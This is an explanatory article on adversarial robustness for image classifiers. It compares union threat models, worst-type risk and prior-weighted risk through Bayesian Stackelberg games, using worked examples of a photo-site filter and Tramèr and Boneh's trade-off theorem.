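# Defending against several types of attacker: the union of threat models and Bayesian priors over attackers

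## What a threat model and a Stackelberg game are

Anyone who defends against deliberate attack, whether with a spam filter or an airport patrol, has to decide in advance which attackers to prepare for. Two bodies of research deal with defending against several possible kinds of attacker. Machine-learning researchers write a threat model for each attacker, stating what that attacker can do to an input, and train a classifier to withstand the worst attack that any of the attackers could make. Game theorists use a model called the Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which they give each kind of attacker a probability and look for the defence with the best expected result.

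A photo-sharing site might screen uploads with an image filter, a neural network that sorts pictures into allowed and forbidden. Two people want to post a forbidden picture. The first changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. The second repaints only a few pixels, using whatever colours get the picture past the filter.

Both methods have worked on real networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would move each one into a chosen wrong class. They called the results adversarial examples, and found one that was hard to tell from the original by eye for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random noise does much less damage. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits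 hardly readable, while far smaller designed changes reduced its accuracy to zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simple model to explain why thousands of invisible changes can have an effect. In this model, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. The attacker moves each value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. No value moves by more than ε, but the shift grows with n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.003 for a picture of three values and by about 3 for a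 colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies the second uploader's method using a single pixel, which could change by any amount. The attack program kept a pool of 400 candidate pixels and colours, combined them to produce new candidates for up to 100 rounds, and needed to see only the network's output probabilities. On the original version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it changed the label of between 23% and 35% of images, depending on the network. The rates were about twice as high or more on another version of the test set, which already contained blurred and otherwise damaged pictures. Such attacks may leave visible specks,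 but people can still recognise the images. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites a study in which nearly all of the 349 participants recognised images with up to about 5% of the pixels distorted.

### Perturbation sets and norm balls

To train against either uploader, the site's operator has to say exactly which changes each can make. The usual device is a perturbation set, S, which contains every change that the attacker may add to one input. Researchers mostly define S by size: they choose a norm, which is a rule for measuring how big a change is, and admit every change up to some radius ε. The result is a norm ball. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the common norms. For a change with entries δ₁, …, δₙ:

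- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

For example, suppose a grey picture has three pixels with brightness values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first uploader shifts all three values by 0.1, and the second shifts only the middle one, by 0.25.

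| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains only the first change, an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.25 contains only the second, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 contains both. The norm therefore determines which kind of attacker the threat model describes. An ℓ∞ budget suits an attacker who makes small changes to many pixels, because it limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, while an attacker can use an entire ℓ1 budget on one pixel.

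The sets differ much more for larger images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 stays inside the ℓ∞ ball, but the change has an ℓ1 norm of about 92 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, far outside the other two balls. The ℓ1 attacker can change a dozen values from 0 to 1, which is over thirty times the change the ℓ∞ ball allows for each value.

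Norm balls are a convenient choice of perturbation set, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used several distance measures and warned that none of them matches human judgement of similarity perfectly. A perturbation set also doesn't have to be a ball. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also use a set of small rotations and shifts of the picture. A full threat model covers the attacker's knowledge as well. Su and colleagues' program had access only to output probabilities, while Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker with complete access to the network and its parameters. They called that assumption conservative and realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it and use the result against the original.

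### Robust risk and adversarial training

Once S is fixed, the operator can measure how well a classifier f holds up. The robust risk is the error rate when an attacker replaces each input by the worst version that S allows:

R(f, S) = E [ max over δ in S of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the images the filter will be used on. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the filter is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the filter misclassifies 6 out of 100 unmodified images, and some allowed change to each of another 30 would make it misclassify them too, its robust risk is 36%.

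In practice a tester can usually only run attacks and count the successes. That gives a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then developed three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

Adversarial training aims at low robust risk directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

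min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, and L is the training loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the network is. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the parameters to make that largest loss small. Each training step finds a perturbation that raises the loss for each picture in the batch, then updates the network on the perturbed pictures. The next step finds new perturbations for the updated network.

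The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random perturbation in S. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. (This counts as descent because raising the loss lowers its negative.) If the step leaves S, PGD projects the perturbation back to the nearest point in S, then steps again. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each pixel change to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.1, if a step of 0.04 takes a pixel change from 0.08 to 0.12, projection reduces it to 0.10. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as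 evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack within the ℓ∞ ball it had trained on. These 2017 figures are now only of historical interest, but the dependence on S is inherent to the method, because a low maximum loss over S guarantees low loss only for the changes in S. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, found that adversarial training only slightly improved robustness to their few-pixel attack. An operator who has trained against the first uploader should therefore not assume that the second will fail.

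### Commitment and best response

A perturbation set describes what an attacker can do, but not what the attacker wants or how often such an attacker appears. The operator needs a game to model those.

In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and another, the follower, observes the commitment and then moves. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to study competing firms, one of which could fix its output before its rival. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) the commitment is absolute, so the leader cannot backtrack later. The follower plays a best response, meaning an action that earns the follower the most given what the leader has committed to. Tambe, Jain and colleagues, in *Game Theory for Security*, map this onto policing. The defender leads by adopting a patrol policy, and the attacker watches the patrols before choosing a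 target. They illustrate it with two targets and these payoffs:

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| t2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has one guard. If the guard always stands at t1, the attacker goes to t2 and the defender loses 10. If the guard always stands at t2, the attacker goes to t1 and the defender gets 0. The defender can do better than both with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. If the guard stands at t1 with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is 1 − 2c from t1 and 2c − 1 from t2, so the attacker prefers t1 when c is below one half. The defender's expected payoff is then 10c, or 4.9 when c = 0.49. When c is just above one half, the attacker switches to t2 and the defender's expected payoff drops to about −5.

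When c is exactly one half, the attacker is indifferent. By convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the attacker picks t1 and the defender gets 5. Game theorists call this outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Tambe and colleagues justify the convention on the ground that the leader can get arbitrarily close to the same payoff by adjusting the commitment until the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants, as with c = 0.49.

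That defence works only if the follower never makes a mistake. If the attacker misjudges the odds at c = 0.49 and goes to t2, the defender loses nearly 10 points. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this problem is general. For generic payoffs (roughly, those with no special coincidences), the best commitment is, with probability one, either pure and stable or mixed and unstable under small deviations in the follower's response. A cautious defender might choose c = 0.4 and accept an expected payoff of 4 to give the attacker a clear preference.

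The ability to commit is itself valuable. If both sides in the example moved at once, the only equilibrium would be for each to choose between the targets with equal probability, and the defender would average 0 instead of the 5 it gets by committing. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show more generally in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in the simultaneous game.

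The two-target game is general-sum, because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, when the guard catches an attacker at t1, the defender gains 10 and the attacker loses 1. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs always sum to zero. Adversarial training is a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a network and the attacker, who can inspect it, chooses the perturbation with the highest loss. If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the defender's loss is the same whichever one the attacker chooses. The zero-sum assumption is strong for the photo site, because an uploader who wants one particular advertisement to stay online gains nothing from the filter's other mistakes.

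### Attacker types and the prior

The operator also doesn't know which kind of uploader it faces. In game theory, an attacker's type is the set of characteristics, such as goals, costs and abilities, that the defender cannot observe. The prior is the defender's probability distribution over types before the attack. A Bayesian Stackelberg game adds types and a prior to the model above. In the version in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026), the leader commits to a mixed strategy, chance draws a type from the prior, and that type plays its own best response. The leader tries to maximize its expected payoff, p₁u₁ + … + pₖuₖ, where pᵢ is the probability of type i and uᵢ is the leader's payoff when type i responds.

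The defender's best commitment can depend on the prior. Suppose the two-target game also has a second type of attacker, who cares only about t2 and attacks it however well it is guarded. If this type has probability 0.2, the best commitment is still c = ½, and the defender expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. If its probability is 0.7, the same commitment loses 2 on average, and the defender does better to station the guard permanently at t2 for a payoff of 0. The best commitment changes when the second type makes up half of all attackers.

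To solve this game, a defender has to know each attacker type's payoffs and probability. Bollini and colleagues call it unreasonable in practice to assume that a defender knows every possible attacker's target preferences.

The photo site's operator can use the list of two attackers in two ways. One is to prepare for the worst attack on the list, by assuming that the uploader will alter each picture with whichever method does more damage to it, faint changes everywhere or strong changes in a few places. The other is to weight the attackers by how likely each is, so that if nine attacks in ten use the faint method, it counts for nine tenths of the loss. Tramèr and Boneh study both the worst case and an average that gives every method equal weight, and they regard the worst case as the more natural measure for security. That seems right if one adversary can choose between the methods. It is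 less obvious if the few-pixel attack belongs to different people, who have no other method and rarely appear. In that case the operator also needs to estimate how rarely they appear, from past uploads or from judgement.

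## How the union, the worst type and the prior-weighted average are related

A third measure lies between the photo site operator's two options, the worst case and the weighted average. Each uploader must use one method for all pictures, and the measure is the higher of the uploaders' overall error rates.

To write all three down, let eᵢ(x) equal 1 if some change in attacker i's perturbation set Sᵢ makes the filter misclassify picture x, and 0 if no change in the set does. The robust risk against attacker i is Rᵢ = E[eᵢ(x)]. Then:

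- the union risk is E[ maxᵢ eᵢ(x) ];
- the worst-type risk is maxᵢ E[ eᵢ(x) ], or maxᵢ Rᵢ;
- the prior-weighted risk is Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of attacker i.

The union risk takes the maximum over attack methods before averaging over pictures, so the attacker can pick a method for each picture. The worst-type risk reverses that order, so the attacker must pick one method for all of them.

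Suppose a test set has ten pictures. The faint method defeats the filter on pictures 1, 2 and 3, and the few-pixel method defeats it on pictures 3 and 4. The union risk is 40%, because at least one method defeats the filter on four of the ten pictures. The worst-type risk is 30%, the risk from the faint method alone. If 90% of uploaders use the faint method and the rest use the few-pixel method, the prior-weighted risk is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%.

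For any classifier and any prior, the risks come in this order:

Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ ≤ maxᵢ Rᵢ ≤ E[ maxᵢ eᵢ(x) ] ≤ Σᵢ Rᵢ

The inequality on the left holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The middle one holds because maxᵢ eᵢ(x) is at least eⱼ(x) on every picture, for any attacker j. Its average is therefore at least Rⱼ for every j, including the attacker with the highest risk. For the inequality on the right, if no attacker succeeds on a picture, the maximum and the sum are both 0. If at least one succeeds, the maximum is 1 and the sum is at least 1. The maximum therefore never exceeds the sum, and averaging over pictures preserves this. Tramèr and Boneh use a special case, that the union risk is at least the equal-weight average, to turn lower bounds on the average into lower bounds on the union risk.

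The union risk equals the worst-type risk when one attacker succeeds on every picture where any other does, and it equals the sum of the individual risks when no two attackers succeed on the same picture. The individual risks therefore don't determine the union risk. If a tester finds a risk of 30% against each of two attackers, the union risk could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. To narrow that range, the tester has to check which pictures each attacker succeeded on.

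Published results usually give accuracy instead of risk, which reverses the order. *S2O*, a 2026 paper on a training method, points out that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy against any single norm. The gap can be large. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) tests a classifier built from several specialist networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It classified 28.40% of pictures correctly under ℓ1 attack, but only 18.23% correctly under each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. About one picture in ten withstood the ℓ1 attack but was misclassified under at least one of the others.

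Researchers do not always use the word "union" in this sense. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of a model's accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack, which is one minus a prior-weighted risk with equal weights. Two classifiers can have the same average but very different union risks.

### Four classifiers and three choices

Suppose the operator has trained four filters with these error rates, in percent.

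| Filter | Type 1 (faint) | Type 2 (few-pixel) | Union | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 38 | 35 |

Let p be the probability that an attacker is of type 1. The prior-weighted risks are:

- A: 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p
- B: 50p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 35p
- C: 30
- D: 35

Filter A has a lower risk than C when 60 − 50p is below 30, which happens when p is above 0.6. Filter B has a lower risk than C when 15 + 35p is below 30, which happens when p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Between those values, C has the lowest risk. C also has the lowest worst-type risk.

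D has the lowest union risk, but no value of p makes it the best choice, because C's risk is five points lower against each type and therefore under every prior. D's union risk is lower than C's because the two types mostly succeed against D on the same pictures. C loses 30% of pictures to each type, but only 10% to both (30 + 30 − 50). D loses 35% to each type and 32% to both. An attacker who already has one method gains 20 points against C by acquiring the other, and 3 points against D.

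The example also shows that the definition of "union" matters. With equal weights, A and D both average 35%, so a tester who reported the average as the union would rank them equal. However, an attacker with both methods defeats A on 65% of pictures and D on 38%.

### The least favourable prior

The lowest risk an operator who knows p can achieve is the smallest of the four expressions above. This risk is 10% when every attacker is of type 1 and 15% when every attacker is of type 2. It rises towards the middle and is highest, at 30%, for any p between 3/7 and 0.6. Any p in that range gives a least favourable prior, meaning one that maximises the defender's lowest achievable risk.

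The 30% matches C's worst-type risk, the lowest of the four. One direction of this match holds in general:

maxₚ min_f Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ(f) ≤ min_f maxₚ Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ(f) = min_f maxᵢ Rᵢ(f)

On the left, the defender sees the prior before choosing a classifier f. In the middle, the defender chooses f first, and the prior is then the worst one for that f. Seeing the prior first cannot hurt the defender, so the left side cannot be larger than the middle. The equality on the right holds because the worst prior puts all its weight on the most damaging type.

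The two sides can differ. If the operator has only A and B, the lowest worst-type risk is 50%, from B. But an operator who knows the prior can always choose a filter with an average risk of at most 33.5%. That maximum occurs at p = 9/17 (about 0.53), where both filters have the same average risk.

Randomising closes this gap. The operator can draw a filter for each upload, choosing A with probability 7/17 and B with probability 10/17. The risk against type 1 is then (7 × 10 + 10 × 50)/17 = 33.5%, and the risk against type 2 is (7 × 60 + 10 × 15)/17, also 33.5%. These figures hold even if the uploader inspects the drawn filter before altering the picture, provided they cannot change methods after seeing it. If uploaders have both methods, the risk under the same random draw is 59%, the weighted average of the two filters' union risks. Randomising does not help a defender with a fixed prior,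 because the average of two expected losses is never below the smaller one.

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which a game has the same value whichever side moves first. In von Neumann's original version, each side has a finite list of options and may randomise over them. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves such theorems for a two-class problem in which the adversary moves the data and the defender may label any region of the input space either way. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) finds that randomised classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the value the defender would get if the adversary had to move first. In both games the adversary chooses perturbations rather than an attacker type, but the results show that a rich enough set of classifiers, or randomising over classifiers, can close the gap between the two values.

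*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a corresponding result for groups of training data instead of types of attacker. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the parameter set is convex and compact, the model with the lowest worst-group risk also minimises the average risk under some fixed weighting of the groups. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so an operator cannot assume that ordinary training with the right prior will produce the classifier with the lowest worst-type risk.

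Even when the values match, the least favourable prior may not identify the right defence. At p = 9/17, filter A, filter B and every lottery over them have the same expected risk. An operator who minimised that risk could therefore choose A alone, which has a worst-type risk of 60%.

Low risk on the training pictures also doesn't guarantee low worst-case risk on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, once to minimise average loss and once to minimise loss on the worst group. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both were right on 41.1% of the worst group at test time. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% after average training and 86.7% after worst-group training. The groups were combinations of hair colour and gender, not types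 of attack, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. A network with no errors on its training data is optimal under every weighting, so the objectives no longer favour different networks.

### Between one prior and all priors

Most defenders know something about p without knowing its exact value. Statisticians handle this with a rule called Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set of priors that the defender considers plausible. The defender picks the classifier whose prior-weighted risk is lowest under the worst prior in Γ:

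min_f max over p in Γ of Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ(f)

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, trace the gamma-minimax idea to Herbert Robbins in 1951 and place it between the Bayesian approach, which works well on average, and minimax, which guards against the least favourable outcome however unlikely. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), the rule is the ordinary Bayes rule when the set of priors Γ contains a single prior, and the minimax rule when Γ contains every prior. For attacker types, the minimax rule is the one with the lowest worst-type risk.

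In the example, an operator who is confident that between 70% and 90% of attackers are of type 1 should compare the filters by their highest risk in that range. The highest risks are 25% for A (at p = 0.7), 46.5% for B (at p = 0.9) and 30% for C, so A is the best choice. If the range is 50% to 80%, A's highest risk rises to 35%, so C is the best choice. Only the ends of the range need checking, because each filter's risk is linear in p. To choose A, the operator only needs to know that p is above 0.6.

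Widening Γ never leads the defender to choose D. With the widest possible set, the defender minimizes the worst-type risk, which is lowest for C. A defender who doubts the prior and responds by allowing more priors still assumes that each attacker has one method.

Using a set of priors Γ also creates a problem that a single prior avoids. The operator can choose a complete plan in advance, with an action for each possible record of past attacks, or it can wait for the record, update every prior in Γ and pick the action with the lowest worst-case loss. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that these two procedures can lead to different actions. An operator who uses a set of priors should therefore decide in advance whether to stick to the plan when the data arrive.

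### Why the union needs weights that vary by picture

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, write the union in terms of weights. On a single picture, the largest of the eᵢ(x) is also the largest weighted average of them, reached by putting all the weight on an attacker who succeeds. So

E[ maxᵢ eᵢ(x) ] = E[ max over w of Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ(x) ]

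where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum over w is inside the average, so each picture gets its own weights. Moving it outside forces every picture to share the same weights:

max over w of E[ Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ(x) ] = max over w of Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ = maxᵢ Rᵢ

In the ten-picture test, the highest risk that weights shared across all pictures can give is 30%, the worst-type risk, with all the weight on the faint method. Weights that vary by picture can give 40%, by using the faint method on pictures 1 to 3 and the few-pixel method on picture 4.

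Lemma 1 in Wang and colleagues' paper makes the same statement for the training loss, with the perturbations written out. Training against the strongest attack for each picture is equivalent to minimising

E[ max over w and δ₁, …, δₖ of Σᵢ wᵢL(θ, x + δᵢ, y) ]

where each δᵢ comes from its own set Sᵢ. Because no weight is negative, maximising the weighted sum over all the perturbations at once is the same as maximising each term separately. What remains is a maximum over w, and it falls on the attack with the highest loss. In practice trainers can learn such weights as training proceeds.

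Wang and colleagues also subtract a penalty, (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖², which pulls the weights on K attacks towards equality. Suppose there are two attacks, with losses of 1 and 0 on the same picture. The best weight on the stronger attack is 1 for γ up to 1 and ½ + 1/(2γ) for larger γ, so it falls to 0.625 at γ = 4 and approaches ½ as γ grows. The penalty gives a range of objectives from the union to the equal-weight average. An intermediate γ can make training more stable, but it does not correspond to any belief about how common the attackers are.

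Weights that depend on the picture can also describe a population in which different types attack different pictures. The prior-weighted risk Σ pᵢRᵢ assumes that every type attacks the same mix. If few-pixel uploaders mostly post screenshots and the filter is weak on screenshots, the expected loss is E[ Σᵢ pᵢ(x)eᵢ(x) ], where pᵢ(x) is the probability that picture x comes from type i. This loss can exceed the worst-type risk, but never the union risk. In the ten-picture test, it reaches 40% if faint uploaders post pictures 1 to 3 and few-pixel uploaders post picture 4. A defender who estimates one overall p for all pictures would miss this extra loss.

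### When the Bayesian game gives the same answers

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) applies the Bayesian Stackelberg game to computer networks and gives each attacker type its own actions as well as payoffs. Its games have several stages, but one stage is enough for the comparison here.

The game reduces to prior-weighted risk if each type's payoff is the defender's loss. Type i then searches Sᵢ for a change that makes the classifier wrong and succeeds on a share Rᵢ of inputs, so the defender's expected loss is Σ pᵢRᵢ. If there is also only one type, whose set is the union of all the Sᵢ, the game reduces to the union risk, because the attacker picks the worst change in that union for each input. Both reductions assume the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong as often as possible.

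If a type of attacker wants something other than to cause as many errors as possible, the expected loss in the game is lower than the prior-weighted risk. Suppose half of all pictures are forbidden, and few-pixel changes can defeat filter A on 70% of forbidden pictures and 50% of allowed ones, which averages to the 60% in the table. An uploader who only wants forbidden pictures posted has no reason to alter allowed ones. If A misclassifies 4% of unaltered allowed pictures, its error rate against such uploaders is ½ × 70 + ½ × 4 = 37%. In general, Rᵢ is the most damage type i can do, so with the same types and probabilities the prior-weighted risk is an upper bound on the expected loss in the game. A defender who models motives may choose a different classifier from one who uses the bound, but that classifier will do worse if the defender is wrong about the motives.

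### What each formulation assumes

| Formulation | List of attackers | Motive | Frequencies | Who chooses the attack, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union risk | Covers every change that any attacker can make | Maximum error | Irrelevant | One attacker picks the method and the change for each input, after seeing the classifier |
| Worst-type risk | Covers every type | Maximum error | Irrelevant | The worst type for the classifier attacks all inputs, choosing a change for each |
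| Prior-weighted risk | Covers every type that appears | Maximum error | Known, and the same whatever the defence | Chance draws the type; the type picks a change for each input after seeing the classifier |
| Set of priors (Γ-minimax) | Covers every type that appears | Maximum error | Known to lie within a range, and the same whatever the defence | The worst prior in the range applies; chance then draws the type |
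| Bayesian Stackelberg game | Covers every type, with its payoffs | Each type's own | Known, and the same whatever the defence | Chance draws the type; the type responds to the defence according to its own payoffs |

No formulation protects against an attack missing from the list, and listing each method separately may not be enough. Tramèr and Boneh study an attacker who divides the budget between two kinds of change. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm balls gains the attacker nothing. With a share β of the budget on one norm and 1 − β on the other, the shift in the classifier's score is at most a weighted average of what each attack could achieve alone. But in Tramèr and Boneh's statistical model, an attacker who combines faint noise with small rotations and shifts defeats certain linear classifiers more often than one who has to choose between them. An operator who lists noise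 and rotation only as separate sets therefore underestimates an uploader who can rotate a picture and then add noise. The operator can correct this by adding the combined set to the list.

The worst-type risk suits a defender who is sure that attackers cannot change methods but has no idea how common each method is. That combination is probably unusual, because a defender who knows so little about the attackers would find it hard to rule out an attacker who can use two methods.

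Knowing the frequencies is also a strong assumption. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to game models that rely on common knowledge, because attackers try to conceal information. Part of their objection is to games in which both sides move at once and both know a common prior over each other's types. If the defender commits to a defence first and the attacker sees it, the attacker doesn't need to guess the defender's beliefs, so only the defender needs a prior. The defender still has to know how each type will respond, which Rios Insua and colleagues also consider unrealistic.

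### Attackers who switch tools

Every formulation with a prior requires the frequencies of the attacker types not to depend on the defence. Whether this holds depends on how the defender has defined the types.

Suppose the operator's records show that 90% of past attacks used faint changes and 10% used a few pixels. With p = 0.9, the operator installs A and expects to lose 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15% of pictures. But the records show only which method attackers used against the old filter, and some of the attackers who used faint changes may also be able to repaint pixels. They had no reason to do so while faint changes worked. Once A blocks most faint changes, they will use whichever method works on each picture.

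Let s be the share of faint-method uploaders who have both methods. They defeat each filter at its union rate, so the expected losses become:

- A: 15 + 49.5s
- B: 46.5 + 4.5s
- C: 30 + 18s
- D: 35 + 2.7s

A is still the best choice if s is below about 0.43, and D is best above that. If all of them can switch, A loses 64.5% of pictures instead of the predicted 15%, while D loses 37.7%. If none can switch, D loses 20 percentage points more than A. The record of past attacks contains no direct evidence about s.

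An operator can avoid the error by defining types according to what attackers cannot change in response to the defence, such as their tools, their access to the system and their goals. The list would then have three types of uploader: one with only the faint method, one with only the few-pixel method and one with both. The probabilities of these types stay the same when the operator changes the filter, even though the attacks change. With the uploader who has both methods on the list, a prior can make D the best choice, which no prior over the two separate methods could do.

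Attackers can switch attacks within their type without changing the prior over types. Sengupta and Kambhampati model a web application whose defender keeps changing its configuration, against three attacker types with separate lists of software vulnerabilities. Their algorithm simulates one type at a time, but it recomputes every type's best response after each step because a change in the defender's policy can lead the other types to switch attacks too. The probabilities of the types stay fixed, which works as long as no attacker learns to use a vulnerability from another type's list.

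The alternative is to forecast attacks separately for each possible defence. Rios Insua and colleagues replace a fixed distribution over attacks with p(a | d), the probability of attack a given defence d. To estimate it, the defender draws an attacker's goals and beliefs from a distribution that reflects the defender's own uncertainty, works out that attacker's best attack against d, and repeats this many times. In their example, fraudsters find that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention and start making several smaller ones instead. A model that treats "large transactions" and "small transactions" as two attacker types would record this as a change in the population, whereas p(a | d) represents it as the same population responding to a new defence.

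Attackers' abilities are more stable than their choices of method, but they also change. An uploader without a few-pixel program this month may download one next month, especially if a filter starts blocking faint changes. The operator can treat an uploader's tools as fixed only for as long as it would take to acquire new ones. If the program is free and easy to use, it is safer to assume that every uploader has it.

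## What can be proved about trade-offs between threat models

An operator who assumes that every uploader has both methods needs one filter that resists both, but such a filter may not exist. Tramèr and Boneh prove that none exists for a simple kind of data, where making a classifier more resistant to faint changes everywhere makes it less resistant to large changes in a few places.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

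Tramèr and Boneh borrow their data model from earlier work on the tension between accuracy and robustness. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- the strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, where p₀ is at least one half;
- the weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and standard deviation 1.

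Here η = α/√d for some constant α, so each weak feature carries less information when there are more of them. On the photo site, forbidden pictures might usually contain one telltale pixel and also be very slightly brighter all over.

Let d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. The sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. Suppose p₀ is also about 98%, so a classifier can use either the sum or x₀ and do equally well on unaltered inputs.

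An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which hardly matters when its mean is 200. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes each feature by 0.04 moves the sum by 400, which shifts its mean from 200 to −200. The classifier that uses only x₀ withstands the ℓ∞ attacker, because a change of 0.04 can't make 1 negative, but the ℓ1 attacker can change x₀ by 2 and turn 1 into −1.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack (0.04) | ℓ1 attack (2) |
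|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| x₀ alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |

### Why no classifier resists both attacks

A cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the two sources of information and resist both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. For an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier's average risk against the two attackers is at least one half:

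R∞ + R₁ ≥ 1

The proof needs only one fixed change per attacker. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by −2yη, which changes their mean from yη to −yη and gives them the same distribution as under the opposite label. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which gives the strong feature the distribution it has under the opposite label.

Now consider inputs whose strong feature comes from the +1 distribution and whose weak features come from the −1 distribution. They can arise from a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or from a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. Nothing in the input distinguishes these two cases. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture, with a −1 strong feature and +1 weak features. Its accuracies are:

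- under the ℓ∞ attack, ½a + ½(1 − b);
- under the ℓ1 attack, ½(1 − a) + ½b.

The accuracies against the two attackers add up to 1, so any gain against one is an equal loss against the other. Attackers who search for the worst change can only reduce these accuracies further.

Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that no classifier has a lower average risk against the pair than random guessing. Their formal threshold is one divided by the number of classes, which equals the error rate of guessing only when there are two classes. A classifier that always answers +1 has a risk of one half against each attacker, so the bound is tight.

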